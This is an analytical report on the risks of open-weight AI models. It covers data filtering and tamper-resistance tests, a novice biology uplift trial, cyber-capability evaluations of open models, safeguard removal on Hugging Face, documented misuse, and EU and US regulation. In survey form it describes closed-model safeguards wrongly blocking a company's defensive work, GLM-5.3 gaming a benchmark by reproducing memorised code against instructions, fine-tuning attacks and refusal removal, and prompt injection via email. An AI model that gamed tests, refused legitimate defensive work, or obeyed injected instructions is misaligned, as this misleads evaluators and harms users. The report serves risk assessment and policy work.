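A language model can answer from what it learned in training or from text in the user's prompt, and filtering the training data affects only the first. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models had not learned the facts in training, but they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A user could connect such a model to a search engine, which would supply passages automatically.

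Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects, made the models much worse at using the supplied text. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood attacks in which the models were both trained further and supplied with text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model which depends on a search engine adds little, because users could do the search themselves. This is true only if they can find and understand the right papers. A model that explains and combines the papers could help a novice considerably. But experts usually search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model without background knowledge may also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

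Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests from almost any of them. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model without it would be of little use to either.

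### Does filtering work in larger models?

The 2026 follow-ups used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but they provide some evidence about the effect of model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. It compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them.

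In the largest models, removing individual tokens worked far better than removing whole documents. Removing tokens left a model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, while removing documents was equivalent to about 30 times less compute. Both effects grew with the size of the model. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although some researchers had feared that a model must understand a subject to know when to refuse.

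In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing medical knowledge while they trained a model with 1 billion weights. The model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to a chosen part of the weights. The method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but it made training less efficient.

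These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many weights as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models would need stricter filters.

The gpt-oss study offers some evidence on filtering from a large model. OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the training data and halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. The result is weak evidence against the kind of filtering O'Brien and colleagues used, because a model can learn a subject from the remaining half of the data. Evo 2's partial recovery of excluded knowledge about viruses is a better reason to doubt such filtering,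 though Evo 2 is a model of DNA, not text.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance that comes from using a model, because a high score on a biology test doesn't show that a model can help someone do laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post published by METR (2026), but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice.

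*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet and 76 to have only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions.

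The models were the best available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
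| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome is far too small to be meaningful. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with the models having cut the success rate by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success.

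Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval extends below 1, it includes both no effect and a lower chance of success. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. The group with language models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend.

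The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, its upper limit makes an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for these novices and models.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Experiments with computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with language models also outperformed experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

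Several observations from the laboratory help explain the difference. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended unsuitable materials, and novices may not know enough to recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Of the participants with language models, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

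*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) used a design between a written test and a laboratory trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and 67 experts assessed them. Such a study can cover dangers that nobody could ethically test in practice, and it can include many more people than a laboratory trial. But it can't show whether someone who writes a good plan could carry it out.

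### Why the trial does not settle the question for later models

Models have improved since the summer of 2025. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general ability than GPT-5, which participants received only partway through the trial. Outsiders can now download and fine-tune a model that is roughly as capable in general as the best ones in the trial, though it may not be as skilled in biology.

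People may also get better at using the models. In Zhang's study, the models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. Hong and colleagues gave their participants only four hours of training in using language models. They also mention newer models built for biology that make fewer errors with DNA sequences. For these reasons, they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

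Uplift may remain limited, because better written answers may not help much if the main obstacle is manual skill. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately. The result is good reason to lower estimates of what novices could do with mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about a model released in 2027, and almost no evidence about trained biologists, since the trial did not include any.

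Its most lasting contribution may be its estimate of the success rate without models, which experts had disagreed about. If a later trial used the same tasks and found an increase of 15 percentage points, the example in METR's post, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 22%, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

### What a developer can learn before publishing

Of these experiments, only the worst-case test examines the finished model quickly enough to fit between training and release. If the developer's staff can make the model dangerous, others probably can too, which is a strong reason not to release it. If the staff fail, that shows only that the methods they had at the time did not work, and better methods may appear after the weights are public.

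There is also no standard way to run such a test. Four of the 16 unsolved problems that Casper and colleagues list concern tampering tests. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards. A defence that survives one attack may fail against another.

Developers have to decide on filtering before training begins, because changing that decision later would mean retraining the model. Experiments with small models can help them choose a filter, but can't show that the finished model is safe. Developers would still have to attack the filtered model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test how it behaves when given hazardous text.

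Trials with people come closest to measuring actual harm, but they are slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post, by one of the organisers, proposes a new trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still reliable. If a trial showed that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, the developer could strengthen its safeguards. The author acknowledges that this plan does not work for irreversible releases.

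A developer could avoid this problem by offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights only after a trial. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 would have been too short for an eight-week experiment, but Meta took six months to follow Muse Spark with an open version. Casper and colleagues also discuss an intermediate stage in which part of the model stays on the developer's servers, though it is unclear how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part. At least some participants in any such trial should use a version altered as OpenAI altered gpt-oss, because testing only the original would underestimate what people could do with the weights.

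## Independent tests and recorded misuse after release

Once a model's weights are public, government institutes and security companies can test it on their own machines without the developer's permission. Most of the tests they published in 2025 and 2026 concern hacking, and their results are fairly consistent about what the strongest open-weight models can do in a simulated attack. Evidence of what people have actually done with open models is much less complete.

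### The UK study of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models whose release dates are known. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks that test a single skill, such as analysing a program or attacking weak cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security could typically solve 18 of the tasks, while 8 require more than ten years' experience.

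AISI also ran the models in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI averaged ten runs per model.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
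| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag in the simulated network. V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5 there, and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro's lag was more than seven months. The evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore depends heavily on GLM-5.2. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few. A model can also stall in one either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

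AISI warns against assuming that the shorter lag will last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and neither open model had matched them.

The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' own prices, a full run of 100 million tokens in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2 in one pair, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro in the other. An attacker could buy about 70 full network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on a real network repeated failures might alert the defenders.

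### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI tested Kimi K3 together with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due to be released.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can, and it earns partial credit for steps short of the top level, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The lowest step is reproducing a crash. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the top level on any task, whereas the strongest closed models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

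In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 44%, so ten runs are too few to tell how reliable Kimi K3 is.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. They are cautious about drawing stronger conclusions because the simulation has no defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers deliberately included.

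The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. On a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

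GLM-5.3 did better that autumn, completing 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

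Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In one test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted change by comparison, but this would not help it find a flaw already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects absolute scores more clearly than the gap between open and closed models.

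### Why estimates of the cyber lag differ

CAISI's earlier tests are consistent with open models lagging far behind closed ones in 2025. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, two sets of hacking tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4, which was about half a year older, scored 66.7% and 46.9%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss also scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, with 49.5%.

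By the following summer the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks. For GLM-5.3, NIST put the lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times, but in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months.

Part of the difference may come from uneven progress among closed models. GLM-5.3 launched in August. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out four months earlier, in April, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex six to seven months earlier, in roughly early February. An index that places GLM-5.3 just above one of the April models gives a lag of four months, while one that places it just below them can give a lag of six to seven months. A very small difference in score could therefore add more than two months to the estimated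 lag.

GLM-5.3 seems close to that line. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has called for mandatory testing of such models, so this result needs independent confirmation.

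An average lag also depends on how many tests of each skill it includes. AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at four months on short tasks and almost seven in the simulated network. Epoch AI's cyber index combined about 15 benchmarks in June, according to a summary at jc-aiwiki, which also separates finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. GLM-5.2 compared better with American models on the first skill than on the second. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it matched leading American models in two companies' tests of investigating incidents and finding flaws. In CAISI's July report, it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

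It is also unclear whether open models are closer to the leaders in hacking than in other work. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI found a five-month lag on narrow cyber tasks. Epoch AI, however, found a larger lag in hacking, at six to seven months, than in general, at four months. The contradiction may come from the choice of tests, because CAISI's general measure includes a private programming test on which GLM-5.2 did poorly. The Epoch AI series also covers different months and models.

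These lags, like the general ones, are measured from the closed models' release dates. The Interconnects article *GLM-5.3* argues that this makes Chinese labs' lag look shorter than it is, because those labs keep improving their own models while American companies test theirs before release.

An open model that trails the best closed models by several months can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Such attacks depend on how quickly users get updates, and a stronger closed model protects users only if defenders use it to work faster.

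### Refusals and safeguards that users can remove

The tests above measure what a model can do, not whether it will refuse a request. A model that refuses a request on the developer's website may not refuse it when run on a user's own machine. CAISI assessed capability and refusal separately for GLM-5.2.

| Property | How CAISI assessed it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Several benchmarks, with closed rivals' outer filters off | Level with Opus 4.6 |
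| Refusal of openly malicious requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose | Refused most |
| Refusal during practical attack tasks | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Never refused |
| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | Private set of questions | Refused less than American models, more than other Chinese ones |
| Safeguards when self-hosted | No test of altered versions | CAISI warns that users can get around them |

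GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's findings are starker than CAISI's but compatible with them, because CAISI's 30 requests announced a harmful purpose, while practical tasks can look like a company checking its own systems. Refusing only when someone admits to bad intentions will stop few competent attackers, but a model that refused every such task would be useless to defenders.

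Other open models were no stricter in practical tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but not consistently enough to impede the testing.

Even a perfect refusal score would be a poor guide to how a model behaves when users host it themselves, because they can alter it. Kumari reports that Anthropic made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and kept most of its normal abilities. Mistral has released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that screens text and images for other models. It can help companies that want to run open models responsibly, but attackers will not install it.

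The safeguards of closed models can also be overridden. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to do this with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each method worked across many kinds of request.

Some protections do last on a user's machine, because a user who runs the model for their own benefit has no reason to remove them. One is resistance to hidden instructions, which a criminal might plant in an email that an AI agent reads. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that testers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. GLM-5.2 withstood all the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried, though closed American models held out longer against attacks tailored to them.

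### Altered models on Hugging Face

People remove refusals from open-weight models on a large scale. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for language models deliberately stripped of their safety training. It identified 12,360 repositories, the folders where users publish files, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only 3,471 held an original altered model. Another 8,164 held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 held mixtures of several models, and 178 held harmful datasets. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 search results and discarded about 30% as false matches, so any mistakes it made affect the totals.

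Of the altered models, 57% were based on Western models and 38% on Chinese models. Multiplying a model family's share within its group by the group's percentage gives a rough estimate of that family's share of all the altered models.

| Model family | Developer | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 30% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 30% |
| Gemma | Google | 10% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 9% |
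| Others and unidentified | – | 21% |

The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. This seems to reflect the popularity of Chinese models. By Lambert and Brand's count, they were the base for 70% of all new derivatives in February 2026, so they are, if anything, underrepresented among altered models, though the two counts use different rules. 10a Labs likewise attributes the rise to Qwen's availability.

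The number of new original models grew from about 89 a month to 338 after a tool released in late 2025 automated their production. Because the tool made models much easier to produce, the increase is weak evidence of greater demand. The most common size, 3 to 8 billion weights, accounts for 41% of the entries. Models this small can run on a laptop and write scam emails, but the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 don't apply to them.

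Each original model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, often under other people's accounts, so deleting the original has little effect. One of the three largest distributors has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, but other users and sites still host copies of many models.

10a Labs then searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use altered models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or harm, and the largest group overall was general chatbots (37%). Most of the 1,643 applications attract little attention. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, or an average of seven each. The count is good evidence that people build tools for misuse, but not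 of how many have been used against victims.

10a Labs counted language models, so its figures also leave out sexual images of real people made without their consent, which come from image models. Kapoor and colleagues found some of the clearest added risk in this kind of misuse in 2024. 10a Labs does mention that Venice.ai, a commercial service, sells image generation designed for sexual content, including a product named after SDXL, Stability AI's open-weight image model. That shows how easily a business can adapt an open image model to sexual content, but it isn't evidence of abuse, because sexual images of invented adults have no victim in the same sense. Kapoor and colleagues' finding remains the stronger evidence, though it doesn't measure how much of the abuse of real people depends on open weights today.

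### Documented criminal use

Some private users leave their models exposed to the internet by mistake, which gives researchers a partial view of how such models are used. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, studied these exposed models for 293 days. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, says the companies could read the owner's standing instructions to the model in about a quarter of cases. They judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harm, including scams, hacking, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. They also found hundreds of models with their safeguards explicitly removed.

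The 7.5% comes to about 2% of all the models they observed. The true share could be higher, since the other three quarters are unknown and a careful criminal would not leave a model exposed. It could be lower, because instructions that could enable harm don't prove that harm occurred.

Criminals also use models that belong to other people. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it the complete instructions for an automated agent meant to find targets, break in and steal data, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). This way, the attackers stay anonymous, don't risk losing their own accounts, and leave the owner to pay for the computing. This is direct evidence of criminal intent, but it does not clearly count against open weights,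 because the attackers looked for paid commercial accounts as well as self-hosted models, and part of their instructions was designed to overcome a commercial model's refusals.

Another case from August 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the attack may not have involved an open model.

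Cases involving closed models are easier to find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 institutions (Telepolis' *Chiny przeszły do ofensywy. Używają w tym celu sztucznej inteligencji* summarises the report). Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a hacking group that used AI at nearly every stage of attacks on Ukrainian targets, with methods resembling those of a known Russian group. The same report includes five cases of scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development*. In July 2026 OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

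*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), concludes that most documented criminal activity has so far involved closed models. These cases show that a closed model's safeguards do not reliably prevent serious misuse, though Anthropic was able to ban and report the accounts it found.

### Defensive use

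The best-known defensive use of an open-weight model is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July 2026 break-in. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on two closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can help to fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The Next Web reports both views. The case supports the narrower claim that refusals can leave defenders without help when they most need it. Developers of closed models could reduce that problem by giving vetted security teams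 a less restricted model in advance. But a company under attack may not have applied for access, and it may not want to send evidence of a break-in to an outside firm, especially one that might be involved.

Open models have also proved useful for finding flaws before criminals do. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* reports that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest in the summer of 2026. Participants looked for weaknesses in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The win does not resolve Papadatos's objection, because a company with Tenzai's expertise may get more out of a model than a typical hospital or council.

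### Why private use leaves few traces

More of the recorded cases involve closed models, but this does not show that criminals prefer them. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their own logs for abuse and publish what they find. Nobody holds comparable logs for a copy of Qwen on a criminal's computer. The victim of a phishing email usually can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model was involved.

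Some invented numbers show how little a lack of records means in these conditions. Suppose that each criminal operation with a privately run model has a 1% chance of leading to a public report that names the model. The chance of seeing no reports at all would then be:

- with 10 operations, 0.99^10, or about 90%
- with 100 operations, 0.99^100, or about 37%.

An analyst who found no reports should consider 10 operations only about 2.5 times as likely as 100. If the chance of a report were 20% per operation, as it might be for a closed model whose developer looks for abuse, 100 operations would almost certainly produce at least one report. Finding none would then be strong evidence that misuse was rare.

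There are other reasons to think criminals used open models less until recently. Closed models were better at hacking, criminals don't need their own hardware to run them, and they can reach them through stolen accounts. If these advantages explain much of the difference, recorded use of open models should increase after the releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although reports may take months to appear. Seized computers would provide better evidence than developers' reports, because police could find the model files on them and, in some cases, a record of what the owner had asked.

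## Laws and government policy on open-weight models

The European Union requires developers of the most heavily trained open-weight models to assess the models' risks, wherever the developers are based. American federal agencies test some models, but no federal law requires a developer to assess a model before publishing its weights. China mainly regulates the services that companies offer to its public. Most of the American proposals of autumn 2026 target Chinese models or foreign distillation of American ones, and few depend on how capable a model is.

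### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Article 53 sets four basic duties. Developers are exempt from two of them if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
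| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

Open weights alone don't qualify a model for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties (2025) rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for those reasons, but Muse Glimmer should, because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

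The exemption exists because a developer who publishes a model has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. But publishing the weights doesn't make a model safer, so the exemption ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the most advanced models and their possible effects on the European market. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for planned open releases because problems are harder to correct after release.

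The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

Llama 3.1-405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold, so Meta would have to meet the full set of duties for it even if its licence qualified as open source. But developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 compliant, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, so people will have been running copies for three years by that deadline.

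Training compute is a poor guide to which open models are dangerous. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, so Z.ai would have needed to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, not counting the later training that made it good at hacking. The Commission could fill this gap by designating such models, but only after noticing them and gathering evidence about them.

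Biological models may fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models altogether. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The larger version of Evo 2 exceeds that compute threshold, at roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but it generates DNA, which is not one of the listed outputs.

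People who modify a model rarely take on the original developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but existing copies of an open-weight model would remain. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this as a general weakness of current rules for open-weight models.

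The EU applies the same thresholds to American, Chinese and European developers, but its penalties are a greater threat to companies with a large European business. Meta has such a business, yet refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance, as TechCentral.ie notes. Meta is still bound by the Act.

### American federal policy

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It recommended collecting evidence on risks, checking it against warning signs, and keeping the ability to act if those signs appeared. In Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, investors from Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies, cite this advice as a sign that official opinion had turned in favour of openness. But the advice was explicitly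 provisional, and the evidence on hacking has changed a great deal since 2024.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. Austin and Barsky (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe it as a notable shift for an administration that had favoured an almost hands-off approach. The order gives central roles to the National Security Agency and the Treasury. Agencies must develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to selected partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

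The order binds agencies but not developers, and the relevant part states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit. An agency that found a dangerous ability in a model could warn the developer and help choose who gets early access, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

On 4 August the White House showed large AI companies a framework for these voluntary tests. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites American press reports in which anonymous sources said the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The sources said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jumped. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its terms. In November *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, a Reuters report carried by HuffPost, also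 described open-weight models as outside the tests.

Leaving open-weight models out of the US government's AI risk review is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing them is of little use after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting them from duties to reduce risk. One practical defence of the exclusion is that the strongest closed models were much better at hacking than open ones, so limited testing time was better spent on the closed models.

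The exclusion doesn't prevent other government tests. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, assessed Kimi K3 before its weights came out and has tested several Chinese models since. Those assessments inform users and officials, but Moonshot AI didn't need CAISI's approval to release the model.

The White House told Reuters that it strongly supports open-weight models. Its August 2026 technology strategy doesn't mention them, but *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete and that a separate AI plan is still due.

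One binding federal order concerns particular open-weight models. It was made public in October and bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. The ban is based on who developed the model, so it doesn't cover Alibaba's Qwen. A month before the order became public, Reuters reported that a government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

### State laws

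California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for developers of frontier models. California's has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish information about a model when they release it and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model.

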